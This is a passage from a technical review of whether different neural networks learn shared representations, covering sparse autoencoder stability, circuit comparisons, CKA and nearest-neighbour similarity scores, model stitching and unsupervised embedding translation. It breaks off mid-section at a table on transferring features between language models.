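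Too little training data can also make a dictionary unstable, even when the SAE does well on other measures. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. SAEs trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed almost as well as the reference. But for one type of SAE on the language model Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of the entries passed Paulo and Belrose's test. The share rose to 17% with 25 million tokens and 29% with 50 million.

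Even these shares may overstate the agreement. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the matching entries have the same position in both dictionaries, such as 2782 and 2782. This would be very unlikely unless the SAEs had started from the same random values, which makes agreement easier. More data does not seem to solve the problem completely, either. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on up to 10 billion tokens, and the share of entries that almost never recurred levelled off at about 8%.

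Ghosh and colleagues also show that matched entries can represent different concepts. At 5 million tokens, matching by encoder vectors and matching by dictionary directions gave the same partner for 67% of the entries. But one of these pairs, with a similarity of around 0.5, matched an entry for medical topics with one for mathematical expressions and code. Song and colleagues had a language model rate the similarity of matched entries' descriptions from 1 to 10. Pairs with a similarity above about 0.58 scored 8.3 on average, while those between 0.34 and 0.58 scored only 4.1. A threshold of 0.7 is therefore somewhat arbitrary but not unreasonable.

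### Which features are stable

The features that recur are mostly common and useful. In Song and colleagues' SAEs, entries active fewer than about 2.4 times per million tokens had an average similarity of 0.51 to their partners, compared with 0.96 for the most frequently active entries. Gerasimov and colleagues separately removed stable and unstable entries from the reconstructions, taking four times as many unstable ones because these are active less often. Removing the unstable entries still harmed the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less.

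The two groups also differ in their automatically written descriptions, which mention substrings for 39% of unstable entries and 11% of stable ones. Descriptions of stable entries more often concern phrases, grammar or broader meanings.

These results support universality for common features, but they are weaker evidence for rare ones. A feature that is active once in ten million tokens, as an unspoken plan might be, would hardly affect a model's average error, however important it was when active.

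A sensible description does not show that a feature is real. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a version of GPT-2 with random weights. In automated tests, written descriptions of many entries still scored highly at predicting their activity, but the entries differed in nearly every run, a failure that the description tests did not detect.

### Comparing dictionaries of different networks

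In 2024, Lan, Torr and colleagues compared SAE dictionaries from different language models and, according to Ghosh and colleagues, found that the features spanned similar spaces across models. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes high similarity across designs, sizes and training methods, but still calls the universality of features an open question. Lan and colleagues' result is compatible with Paulo and Belrose's, because two dictionaries can span similar spaces without sharing many entries, whether the SAEs were trained on different networks or on the same one.

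Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, avoided having to pair separate dictionaries by training one SAE on three image networks: DinoV2, SigLIP and a standard classifier called ViT. The SAE has 6,144 entries. Each entry has a separate direction for each network but only one level of activity for a given image. At every training step, the SAE computes the entries' activity from the activations of one randomly chosen network, then uses it to approximate the activations of all three. Each entry therefore corresponds across the three networks by design.

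The shared entries included colours, basic shapes, object parts, whole objects and groups of objects. The team also reports a strong correlation between how universal a concept was and how important it was, which agrees with the finding that the stable entries of ordinary SAEs contribute most to reconstruction. Some of the correlation may come from the method, because an entry that helps to reconstruct all three networks' activations reduces the training error for each of them, so training favours entries that are both shared and useful. The method also found shared concepts that SAEs trained on one network had missed. Those could be real features, or combinations that appeared only because training rewarded sharing. DinoV2 had some features of its own despite that reward, which is fairly good evidence that it really differs from the other two networks.

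Crosscoders are a similar tool that researchers have used to compare a model before and after fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose). Each entry again has one level of activity, shared by both models, and a separate direction for each. If an entry's direction in the original model has almost no length, the feature appears to be new.

The sparsity penalty can create this appearance when the feature is not new. Suppose a feature has strength 0.2 in the original model and 1 in the fine-tuned one. If the crosscoder rebuilds it with strengths *a* and *b*, and the penalty has a weight of 0.5, training minimises

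(0.2 − *a*)² + (1 − *b*)² + 0.5(*a* + *b*)

The best value of *b* is 0.75. The best value of *a* is zero, because any increase would raise the penalty by more than it reduces the error. The crosscoder therefore assigns the feature to only one model, even though it exists in both.

A crosscoder can also give one concept two entries, one for each model, that are active on nearly the same inputs. Each entry then looks like a feature that the other model lacks. Researchers can look for such pairs by comparing when entries are active. To check whether the length penalty has wrongly removed a direction from the original model, they can fit that direction again without the penalty and see whether it helps to rebuild the model's activations. TopK methods have no length penalty, so they avoid this error, but they may still split one concept into two entries.

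### Circuits

Networks could share features but connect them differently, so matching circuits is a separate test. *A Practical Review* lists several simple components that researchers have found in multiple language models, including induction heads. When a passage repeats, these attention heads attend to its earlier occurrence and help the model copy what came next. Similar circuits may also exist outside transformers. *Towards Universality* (2024) compared transformers with Mamba, a language model of a different design, and found that their circuits had analogous structures but differed in some details.

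The evidence is weaker for circuits that perform whole tasks. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* examined how models with 1.7 to 9 billion weights decide which of two numbers is larger. In models from the Qwen family, a few attention heads supplied the relevant information, and the circuit was much the same at every size. In other families, the information appeared in earlier layers and was spread over many components. Models in one family usually share much of their design and training data, so agreement within Qwen is easier to explain than agreement between different companies' models would be.

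*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about tasks that combine simpler operations. In all three models it examined, each with around a billion weights, induction heads and heads that attend to the previous token formed within the first 2% of training, but the circuits for the combined tasks differed between models. The study did not test larger models, but if they differ as much, a circuit found in Llama 3 70B would not carry over to Claude or GPT-4. It suggests that some regularities may hold within a type of model, such as those that send each token through only some of their weights.

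The tools for finding circuits are unstable, as are those for learning dictionaries. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted circuits from five Pythia models with an automated method that removes connections one at a time and keeps those that matter for a task. The main task was to copy the next token of a repeated sequence. They used common tokens for some circuits and rare tokens for others. Five sets of tokens and three repetitions of each set per model gave 75 circuits.

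Different sets of tokens gave circuits with different connections, and circuits for rare tokens were larger, but the circuits were less specialised than these differences suggest. Connections that appeared only in the circuits for one set of tokens also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most sets were enough for at least 99% of the circuit's performance. Internal activations could also be swapped between common and rare tokens without disrupting the computation. Even repeated runs with the same kind of tokens produced different circuits that did the same thing.

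Makou and colleagues think this happens because models have redundant routes. If either of two connections is enough, the method can remove one and keep the other, and a small change in the input can change which one it keeps. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow two rules, copying from the prompt and answering from memory, and confirmed that six of them used different components for each rule. In those six models, the tests found differences in both structure and function.

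A further complication is that many studies test a circuit while keeping every outgoing connection of its components, even those the circuit-finding method had removed. This raised measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the circuit's own connections. Two circuits can therefore both seem to work because of connections that neither contains.

All of these comparisons were within single models, so they do not show that Qwen and the other families compare numbers in the same way. A difference in the layer where the information first appears is also harder to dismiss than a different list of connections. But a claim that two models use different circuits needs a baseline, as a claim about dictionaries does, so researchers should first know how much the circuits vary when they run the same method repeatedly on one model.

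A test of function gives clearer evidence. In *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery*, Thasarathan, Kowal and colleagues trained a tool on pairs of large image networks to find features that both use across several layers. They then extracted each network's circuit for recognising a class, such as rabbits, and kept only the features common to both circuits. A few hundred shared features preserved 89 to 98% of the full circuits' accuracy in both networks. The team also transferred a class from one network to the other without further training, which would be difficult unless the shared features played similar roles in both.

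Each pair also shared hundreds of features that only one network's circuit used. So two networks can have the same feature but rely on it to different degrees when they recognise the same animal.

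## Similarity scores between large released models

Matching networks part by part is slow, and the result depends on the tool used. Researchers comparing dozens of released models usually compute a single similarity score for each pair. The score measures how similarly two models arrange the same inputs, but it doesn't identify any features or circuits. These scores are the best-known evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, and in 2026 several teams disputed what they mean.

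### Two ways to score similarity

Both main kinds of score compare relations between inputs, so they work even if one model's activation vectors are longer than the other's.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses every pair of inputs. For each model, the researcher subtracts the average activation from all the activations, then takes the dot product of every pair. This gives a table *K* for one model and a table *L* for the other. The score is

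CKA = Σ*KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ* / √(Σ*Kᵢⱼ*² × Σ*Lᵢⱼ*²)

where the sums run over all pairs of inputs. It is 1 if the tables are proportional, so rotating a model's activations or multiplying them all by the same number makes no difference.

In the earlier example with coloured shapes, network C multiplies network A's colour neuron by 10. A's table contains 0.5 for each object paired with itself, −0.5 for objects that differ in both colour and shape, and 0 for the rest. The corresponding entries for C are 25.25, −25.25 and either 24.75 or −24.75. The top of the CKA fraction is 101 and the bottom is 141.4, so A and C score 0.71. A and network D, which has one neuron per object, score higher, at 0.82, even though no linear map turns A into D. CKA therefore does not measure whether two networks have the same features.

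Mutual nearest neighbours ignores most pairs. For each input *i*, the researcher lists the *k* closest other inputs in each model, *N*(*i*) and *N*′(*i*), and counts how many are on both lists. The score is the average of

|*N*(*i*) ∩ *N*′(*i*)| / *k*

over all inputs. With *k* = 2, networks A and C score 1.

The choice of *k* matters a great deal. Suppose two networks, E and F, each have a single neuron, with these activations for eight photographs:

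| | Beagle | Terrier | Poodle | Husky | Four trucks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 100, 101, 103, 104 |
| F | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 100, 103, 101, 104 |

The beagle's nearest neighbour is the terrier in E but the poodle in F, and the other seven photographs also have different nearest neighbours in the two networks. The score is therefore 0 with *k* = 1. It rises to 0.75 with *k* = 2 and to 1 with *k* = 3, when each dog's neighbours are the other three dogs. CKA is 0.999, because the distance between dogs and trucks is much larger than the other distances. CKA and the score with *k* = 3 are thus nearly perfect even though the networks disagree about which dogs are alike and agree only on what is a dog.

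### What Huh and colleagues measured

Huh and colleagues first tried CKA and found only a very weak trend, even among models of the same kind. They then switched to mutual nearest neighbours, arguing that CKA is too strict because it depends on exactly how similar unrelated things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates. The argument is reasonable and they were open about the switch, but choosing a score after seeing the results makes it easier to find a trend.

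The main comparison used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. An image network received each picture and a language model received its caption. The language models came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. The image networks were transformers of various sizes, trained in five ways: to classify pictures, to fill in hidden parts of pictures (MAE), to represent pictures without labels (DINOv2), to match pictures with captions (CLIP), and to match pictures with captions before being fine-tuned to classify (fine-tuned CLIP).

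For each pair of models, the team compared every layer of one with every layer of the other, using *k* = 10, and kept the highest score. They capped unusually large activation values, which are common in transformers, before measuring distances.

The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the image networks, and the relationship was roughly linear. CLIP models had the highest scores, as expected, since they learn from captions, and their scores fell after fine-tuning. Language models that matched DINOv2 more closely also did better on tests of common sense and arithmetic. Longer, more detailed captions raised the scores.

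But the scores only reached 0.16. At that score, two models share an average of 1.6 of an input's ten neighbours, compared with about 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a major difference between the models.

They also compared 78 image networks with each other on 1,000 photographs of places. Networks that did well on more of 19 standard tasks had more similar neighbours, while the weaker networks varied more. The weaker networks may have varied more because of differences in their training data, which makes the result less convincing. Of the 78 networks, 56 had each trained on a different dataset from a collection that included many artificial images.

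### How unrelated models can get high scores

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger and colleagues identified two reasons why larger models score higher even if they have nothing in common.

Width can raise the similarity score between two networks even when they are unrelated. Suppose two networks each produce *d* random activations for each of *n* inputs. No neuron in one is related to any neuron in the other, but in a finite sample the squared correlation between two neurons is still about 1/*n* on average. These accidental correlations add up over *d*² pairs of neurons, so the expected CKA is about *d*/*n* when *d* is much smaller than *n*. With 1,000 inputs, it is about 0.1 for 100 neurons and about 0.5 for 1,000 neurons. In Huh and colleagues' comparison, *d*/*n* ranged from 0.19 to 8.

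The mutual nearest neighbours score hardly has this problem. Its chance level is *k*/(*n* − 1), or about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs, regardless of how wide the models are.

The other reason is that deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs, while two 40-layer networks have 1,600, so the highest score arising by chance will usually be higher for the deeper networks. More capable models tend to be both wider and deeper, so either effect could be mistaken for convergence.

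Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling. They reassigned the captions to the wrong pictures at random, recomputed the score for every pair of layers and again kept the highest. Repeating this many times shows what the whole procedure produces when there is no real correspondence. They took roughly the 95th percentile of these results as a threshold and calculated

corrected score = (observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

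with negative values set to zero. On artificial random activations the corrected scores stayed at zero, as they should.

They then repeated Huh and colleagues' comparison with 204 pairs of models. The table gives the correlation between each score and the capability of the language model:

| Score | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance (the mismatch left after the best rotation) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
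| Mutual nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

A version of CKA that uses only the distances between close neighbours showed no similarity after correction. So the models' representations became increasingly similar in which inputs are close together, but not in how close they are. Comparisons between video networks and language models gave similar results, provided the video networks were large.

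Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods. They describe this as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, not a refutation. Their claim that the trend in CKA disappears is slightly overstated, given a correlation of 0.45.

### Whether the correction removes too much

The correction may hide a real trend. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) point out that the threshold depends mostly on the pair of layers with the highest chance level, which is not necessarily the pair with the highest real score.

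Suppose a small model's best CKA is 0.50 and its highest chance level is 0.20. The corrected score is 0.30/0.80, or 0.38. A larger model has a best score of 0.55, but one of its layers spreads its activations over many more dimensions and raises the highest chance level to 0.40. Its corrected score is 0.15/0.60, or 0.25. The correction makes the larger model appear less similar, even if the layer that scored 0.55 had a low chance level.

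Shi and colleagues measured how CKA changed with model size in four families of language models. The numbers are average rank correlations with size, so 1 means that the score rose at every step:

| Family | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When they compared layers chosen in advance, either the middle or the last, the corrected trend kept its original direction in all four families. They conclude that whether models converge on a global geometry remains an open question, which seems right, though the evidence for convergence is thin. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, too few for a trend to be statistically significant.

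They also found that Huh and colleagues' cap on large values affects the direction of some trends. For the middle layers of BLOOMZ, removing the cap changed the trend in CKA from 0.70 to −1.00 and the trend in mutual nearest neighbours from 0.84 to −0.92. The cap is reasonable, since a few extreme values can otherwise dominate every distance, but a claim about what models converge on should not depend so heavily on a preprocessing step.

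### A larger comparison set

In a set of 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car. Two models can then agree because the set contains no closer match. With millions of pictures, the nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose for an image network, but a caption about the same make of car for a language model.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Back into Plato's Cave* by keeping the original 1,024 inputs and looking for their neighbours in much larger sets. They mainly compared DINOv2 with a 3-billion-weight version of OpenLLaMA.

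| | Among 1,024 | Among 15 million |
|---|---|---|
| *k* = 10 | 0.135 | 0.008 |
| *k* = 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 |

With 15 million candidates, the models shared less than 1% of their ten nearest neighbours. That is still thousands of times the chance level, but far below the score for identical representations, which is 1 regardless of the number of candidates.

Part of this fall is unavoidable. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) points out that neighbour scores fall as the comparison set grows, even if the relation between two models is unchanged. Similarly, two maps that disagree about the position of every house by 100 metres will mostly agree on which house is nearest to which in open countryside. In a dense town they mostly won't, even though the maps differ by the same distance in both places.

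Koepke and colleagues answer this with pairs of models that receive the same kind of input, such as two sizes of OpenLLaMA, or DINOv2 and the image half of CLIP. These pairs still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger sets. In terms of the analogy, the disagreement between an image network and a language model is much larger than 100 metres. Similarly, when Shi and colleagues enlarged a set of captioned photographs from 256 to 16,384, scores between image networks and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085, scores between two image networks fell more slowly, and scores between Pythia models with different seeds barely changed.

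However, the comparison is not completely fair, because two language models receive the same caption, while an image network is given a picture that the caption only partly describes. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from the captions rather than the models.

The tendency of better language models to match DINOv2 more closely also depended on the size of the picture set. It disappeared among a million pictures with *k* = 10, but returned when *k* was 1% of the set's size.

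Koepke and colleagues also checked whether the original trend had continued in newer language models. They tested 55 models, including recent ones that outperform the strongest model in the 2024 study. On four tests of reasoning and knowledge, a line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' scores worse than guessing their average. The trend partly continued when they measured capability by how well the models predicted ordinary text or answered common-sense questions. The trend has therefore weakened, but how much depends on how capability is measured.

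### Whether "local" agreement is agreement on categories

Gröger and colleagues call agreement on ten nearest neighbours local. Koepke and colleagues reply that this is coarse, because ten out of 1,024 is about 1% of the set. If ImageNet's 1,000 categories are equally common, for example, the nearest 1% of its photographs could hold ten entire categories, such as ten breeds of dog. Two models could then agree on the nearest 1% without agreeing on any breed.

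On this view, the "local" agreement that remained after Gröger and colleagues' correction and the "global" agreement that did not are two measurements of the same rough overlap. The shuffling test does not contradict this, because it can show that agreement is not due to chance but does not measure how fine the agreement is.

Koepke and colleagues are right about the scale. They found that scores stay stable in larger sets if *k* remains 1% of the set, and Shi and colleagues found that scores with *k* = 10 and *k* = 100 were within 4% of each other when *k* was the same fraction of the set. Results from 1,024 pictures therefore describe the nearest 1% of pictures and provide little information about closer neighbours.

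It is less clear that models agree on categories but disagree within them. Koepke and colleagues tested this with ImageNet photographs and detailed captions written by the language model Gemini. They ranked all the distances between representations in each model and correlated the rankings across models. The correlation between image networks from different families was about 0.82. Correlations between image networks and language models were only 51 to 58% as high. With CKA, which depends mostly on the largest differences, the scores between image networks and language models were 83 to 92% as high as those among image networks.

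They also simplified each model's activations to a few main directions of variation. Agreement was highest with three directions, at 0.75, and fell to 0.55 as they added the rest. The added directions brought each model's simplified activations closer to its full representation, so they were not just noise. This is good evidence that the models share a rough layout but differ in the details.

The within-category comparison fits the account less well. When the team ranked only distances between photographs of the same category, agreement between the image networks and language models was 77 to 85% of the agreement among the image networks. When the team compared only the average positions of the categories, the correlation was 0.79, about 84% of the 0.94 for the least similar pair of image networks. By this measure, the models agreed nearly as well within categories as between them. So the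 models share some fine structure, though it is far too weak to produce the same nearest neighbours among millions of pictures.

Huh and colleagues had anticipated part of the criticism, writing in 2024 that two models cannot converge fully if their inputs contain different information, and that this limit might or might not matter in practice. Koepke and colleagues found that longer captions helped only up to 100 to 250 words, after which a gap remained. They discussed the disagreements with Phillip Isola, one of Huh's co-authors, and thanked him in their paper for his openness.

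### Which inputs are related, and how far apart they are

Unlike mutual nearest neighbours, CKA is global and depends on exact distances. To separate these two properties, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* introduces a global score that does not depend on exact distances. For each model, it links all 1,024 inputs into a minimum spanning tree, which is the connected network with the smallest total length and always has 1,023 links. The score is the share of links that two models have in common. It rose with capability, and its rank correlation with mutual nearest neighbours was 0.968 across the same 204 pairs of models.

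The paper takes this as evidence of global convergence, but Shi and colleagues give a simpler explanation. A minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour. In their comparison, these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links that two models shared, so the new score largely repeats the old one with *k* = 1. The other shared links were more common than expected by chance in nearly all pairs of models, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that they increased with model size.

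The paper's results on distance are more informative. It gives each shared neighbour or link a weight that shrinks as the two models' distances diverge:

weight = exp(−|log(distance in one model / distance in the other)| / *τ*)

First dividing each model's distances by a typical large distance removes differences in overall scale. If two distances differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 when *τ* is 1, 0.39 when *τ* is 0.1, and almost zero when *τ* is 0.01. At these three settings, the neighbour scores fell on average to 86%, 39% and 6% of their original values, and the tree scores fell at almost the same rate.

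Some decline is inevitable, because a stricter requirement can only lower the score. More importantly, the trend with capability also flattened. More capable models agreed more on which inputs belong together, but showed much less sign of converging on the distances between them.

Shi and colleagues tested whether one model simply stretches long distances more than the other. They looked for a rule that converts one model's distances into the other's while keeping their order. Such a rule explained almost nothing beyond what a straight line did, so the models differ in which pairs of inputs are further apart.

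### Captions, common words and sparse features

The inputs can also lower a score. Two people might caption the same photograph "a dog on a beach" and "a windy afternoon by the sea", and a language model's activations for the two captions will differ.

Kutlu (2026), in *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations*, estimates this effect using several captions for each picture or video. What a model's activations for different captions of the same scene have in common reflects the scene, and the remainder reflects the wording. Under some assumptions about this remainder, the observed CKA is a product:

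observed CKA = corrected CKA × image reliability × text reliability

The reliabilities are 1 if the choice of caption or video frames makes no difference. For example, suppose the image reliability is 1. A language model with a corrected CKA of 0.50 and a text reliability of 0.80 then has an observed score of 0.40. Another model with a text reliability of 0.95 has a higher observed score, 0.43, even though its corrected CKA is only 0.45.

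The correction also changed the ranking of real models. A sentence encoder with only 22 million weights scored higher than every language model with 7 billion weights, but after correction it fell behind the Pythia family on a set of video clips. Kutlu checked the method by using two captions per clip to predict the score for averages of 6, 12 and 18 captions, with an average error of at most 0.004. The correction cannot restore information missing from every caption, so the corrected score measures agreement with a typical caption rather than with the scene itself.

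Kutlu's results are about CKA, and nobody has shown how much of the collapse in neighbour scores comes from captions. The results still mean that comparisons between language models can be misleading when each picture has only one caption.

Bangachev and colleagues theorise that networks share a short list of attributes for each input. To look for those attributes, they trained an SAE on each of 30 sets of activations from image networks, language models and models trained on both images and text. Neighbour scores usually rose, especially between images and text, when they compared the active dictionary entries instead of the raw activations. Scores for MAE networks, which had matched other models poorly, rose a great deal. This supports the idea that part of the disagreement comes from how models encode shared attributes. But each comparison used 1,000 inputs and *k* = 10, so it also describes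 only the nearest 1% of inputs, and none of the models had more than 4 billion weights.

They also found that models agree more about common words than about rare ones. The drop in score was roughly proportional to 1/√*f*, where *f* is the word's frequency, which is how the error in an average usually grows as the sample shrinks. The pattern remained when they compared only words of the same grammatical type, or only words that each model processes as a single token. Similarly, rare SAE features were the least likely to recur between training runs.

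### What a score can show about concepts

A neighbour score well above chance shows that two models draw some of the same broad distinctions, as image networks and language models clearly do. The score is an average over all inputs and everything the models represent about them, so it does not show that the models share any particular concept.

Suppose a concept matters for only one of 1,024 inputs, and one of the models lacks it. At worst, that input's ten neighbours all change and it disappears from, say, ten other inputs' neighbour lists. This affects 20 of the 10,240 places on the lists, so the score falls by about 0.002. That difference would be too small to notice in any of these studies, even if the concept were an important one, such as whether a person is lying.

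A low score is also weak evidence that a concept is missing. If an image network arranges cars mainly by pose and a language model arranges them mainly by make, a car's nearest neighbours will differ between the two. Yet a linear probe might find both properties in both models, provided the captions mention them. Similarly, the CKA between networks A and C is only 0.71, although they have exactly the same features.

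Scores of this kind also cannot solve the disjunction problem about dogs and badly lit horses, as Landau and Keren point out.

To test whether two models share a fine distinction, researchers need inputs that differ in that distinction and in little else. For example, testing whether two language models both separate suspicion from curiosity would require pairs of passages that are alike except for the speaker's attitude. Koepke and colleagues' comparison within ImageNet categories partly meets this requirement, but images in a category such as "beagle" can still differ in pose, background and lighting.

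## Translating one model's representations into another's

Researchers can convert one model's activations with a simple map and pass them to a second model, or to a tool built for the second model. This tests whether the second model can use the first model's activations, which similarity scores don't show. If the second model or the tool still works, the two models may represent the same things in different coordinates.

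### Joining halves of different networks

The oldest version of this test is model stitching. A researcher connects the early layers of one network (the sender) to the late layers of another (the receiver) through a small layer, usually linear. The researcher trains only this connecting layer to make the combined network do its task well.

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, used the late layers of AlexNet as the receiver. AlexNet alone mislabels 43% of ImageNet photographs. With another network's early layers plugged in directly, the error was over 99%. With a stitching layer, it depended on where they made the join and what the sender had trained on:

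| Sender's training photographs | Join after layer 1 | After layer 3 | After layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 43% | 46% | 50% |
| ImageNet and Places | 43% | 47% | 52% |
| Places only | 43% | 50% | 65% |

The first layers were interchangeable between networks, but the later ones were more specific to the task. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) found that a single affine layer (a linear map plus a constant) could often connect networks with the same design but different random seeds, with little loss in performance.

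Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, described two extremes. In the "snowflakes" scenario every network learns its own incompatible representations, while in the "Anna Karenina" scenario all successful networks learn similar ones. Their image networks were closer to the second. Stitching together networks trained from different seeds added at most 3 percentage points of error, and stitching a network trained with labels to one trained without them added at most 5. Early layers from a network trained on more data improved a weaker network when stitched into it. Layers from an untrained network gave high error, which suggested that the stitching layer alone did not explain the low error between trained networks.

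Stitching can work well even when the activations contain information that the receiving network doesn't use. Appending 1,000 random numbers to every activation lowers CKA, but a stitching layer can discard them. Stitching can also work in only one direction. In the earlier example with coloured shapes, a linear map turns network D's activations into A's, but none does the reverse. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) therefore counts two representations as functionally similar only if stitching works well in both directions.

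### When unrelated networks fit together

In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) showed that stitching can succeed even when two networks represent completely different information. They put handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, with every 0 on red, every 1 on green, and so on. The receiver had learned to use only the digit's shape, while the sender had trained only on plain patches of colour. On the coloured digits, the stitched network was more accurate than the receiver alone, so by the usual standard the two were compatible.

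Information about shape might have leaked through the colour network, so Smith and colleagues used plain colour patches as inputs and stitched the network to a receiver trained on grey digits. Accuracy was 100% wherever they joined the two networks. They then replaced the sending network with clusters of random numbers, one for each class. When they stitched these clusters into the later layers of an ImageNet network, accuracy was 97 to 100%, compared with the network's 76% on real photographs.

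The likely explanation is that a classifier's late layers only need a distinct cluster for each class. If the centres of ten clusters are linearly independent, a linear map can send them to any ten points, including those that the receiving network classifies as 0, 1 and so on. Accuracy fell when the team added enough noise to make the clusters overlap. They could also stitch a digit network to itself so that it called every 7 an 8, and this worked especially well at later layers. So a stitching layer can change what representations mean as well as translate them. The untrained network in the 2021 control probably failed because its activations did not form neat clusters.

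The experiments with random numbers are unusual because the stitching layer was trained on a task that the receiver had never done. The coloured-digit experiment is harder to dismiss, since both networks could already do that task. Earlier, *Model Stitching* (2023) had also reported high accuracy when joining late layers of one network to much earlier layers of another, which would be surprising if stitching only connected equivalent representations.

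One remedy is to train the stitching layer to reproduce the receiving model's activations for the same input, instead of the correct final answer. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) recommends this as a compromise between comparing geometry and comparing behaviour. This method constrains the stitching layer much more, because each input provides hundreds or thousands of target numbers instead of a single label.

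*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) proposes also checking what each network ignores. For example, a network that uses shape should treat a red 7 and a green 7 alike, while a network that uses colour should treat a red 7 and a red 8 alike. Accuracy cannot reveal this difference when each digit always appears in its own colour.

### Translating text embeddings without matched pairs

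Reproducing the receiver's activations requires both models to process the same inputs. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) removed this requirement for text embedding models, which turn a whole passage into one list of numbers for uses such as search. Its method, vec2vec, starts with a million embeddings from each model. The two sets come from different passages, so there are no matching pairs to learn from.

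Each model has an input adapter, a small network that converts its embeddings into a shared space. A common network processes the result, and an output adapter converts it into the other model's space. Training combines four goals:

- **Adversarial loss:** Another network learns to distinguish translated embeddings from real ones, while the translator learns to make them indistinguishable. The same contest takes place in the shared space.
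- **Reconstruction:** An embedding that goes into the shared space and back to its own model should be unchanged.
- **Cycle consistency:** An embedding translated into the other model's space and back should also be unchanged.
- **Preserved relations:** The dot products between embeddings should stay the same after translation.

A wrong translation can meet all four goals if the cloud of embeddings is symmetrical, as in the earlier example where swapping network A's two neurons confused the red circle with the blue square. The method can therefore work only if the cloud of real embeddings is irregular enough. Similarly, someone could line up two unlabelled maps of an island if its coastline were ragged, but not if the island were perfectly square.

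The team tested five text models with 109 to 278 million weights, plus CLIP, which also learned from images. They translated each embedding and checked whether the closest real embedding was the one for the same passage. Three of the text models started from the same older model, BERT, and their embeddings matched almost perfectly without any translation, so the six translations among them are weak evidence. The first three rows of the table below show averages for the other 14 translations, for which untranslated embeddings scored 0%.

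| Text | Candidates | Average accuracy | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and Wikipedia answers | 8,192 | 95% | 82–100% |
| Tweets | 800 | 92% | 53–100% |
| Medical records | 8,192 | 21% | 1–60% |
| Questions and Wikipedia answers, to or from CLIP | 8,192 | 24% | 0–72% |

The result in the first row is remarkable for a method that uses no matched examples. The translators were trained only on the kind of text in that row, but they still did well on tweets. Medical records are more alike, so finding the right one depends on smaller differences.

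The average cosine similarity between translated and correct embeddings does not reveal this failure. For one pair of models, it was 0.83 on the Wikipedia material and 0.82 on medical records, although accuracy fell from 84% on the Wikipedia material to 1% on the medical records. A comparison method that almost never found the right match also scored 0.83 on the Wikipedia material. A high cosine similarity may therefore mean only that a translation is in the right general region.

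Even imperfect translations can leak private information. Jha and colleagues tried to reconstruct 50 company emails using only their translated embeddings. A language model judged that the reconstructed text revealed something about the original for up to 80% of the emails.

The method is also fragile. For the pair of models the researchers examined most closely, accuracy fell from 91% to zero when they removed any one of cycle consistency, the preserved relations or the adversarial training in the shared space. Accuracy was 1% with 10,000 embeddings from one of the models and 81% with 50,000. Training was unstable, so they ran it several times and kept the best result. A follow-up, *mini-vec2vec* (2025), uses linear transformations, which have much less freedom to create a match.

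Jha and colleagues take their results as evidence for a "Strong Platonic Representation Hypothesis", that such translations can be learned for networks trained with the same objective on the same kind of data. All of the models they tested learned to place texts with similar meanings close together, and both sets of training embeddings came from the same collection of text, so the result provides little evidence about models with different purposes or about the internal layers of a chatbot.

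Translating between images and text is harder. Researchers have matched the two without paired examples, but Koepke and colleagues point out that the experiments used restricted datasets such as CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, which have 100 categories each, and that the results do not scale to realistic data. This fits their finding that image networks and language models share very few close neighbours among millions of pictures.

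### Moving probes, steering vectors and features

A more practical test of a translation is to use it to transfer tools between language models. One such tool is the steering vector, a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. If an affine map turns model A's activations into model B's, so that *h_B* ≈ *P h_A* + *b*, then a steering vector *v* for A becomes *Pv* in B. The constant *b* drops out because a direction is a difference between two activations.

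Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, trained such maps between small and large models of the same family. The maps had to reproduce activations, not the right next word. The table gives the prediction error (lower is better) for the original models and for the stitched ones:

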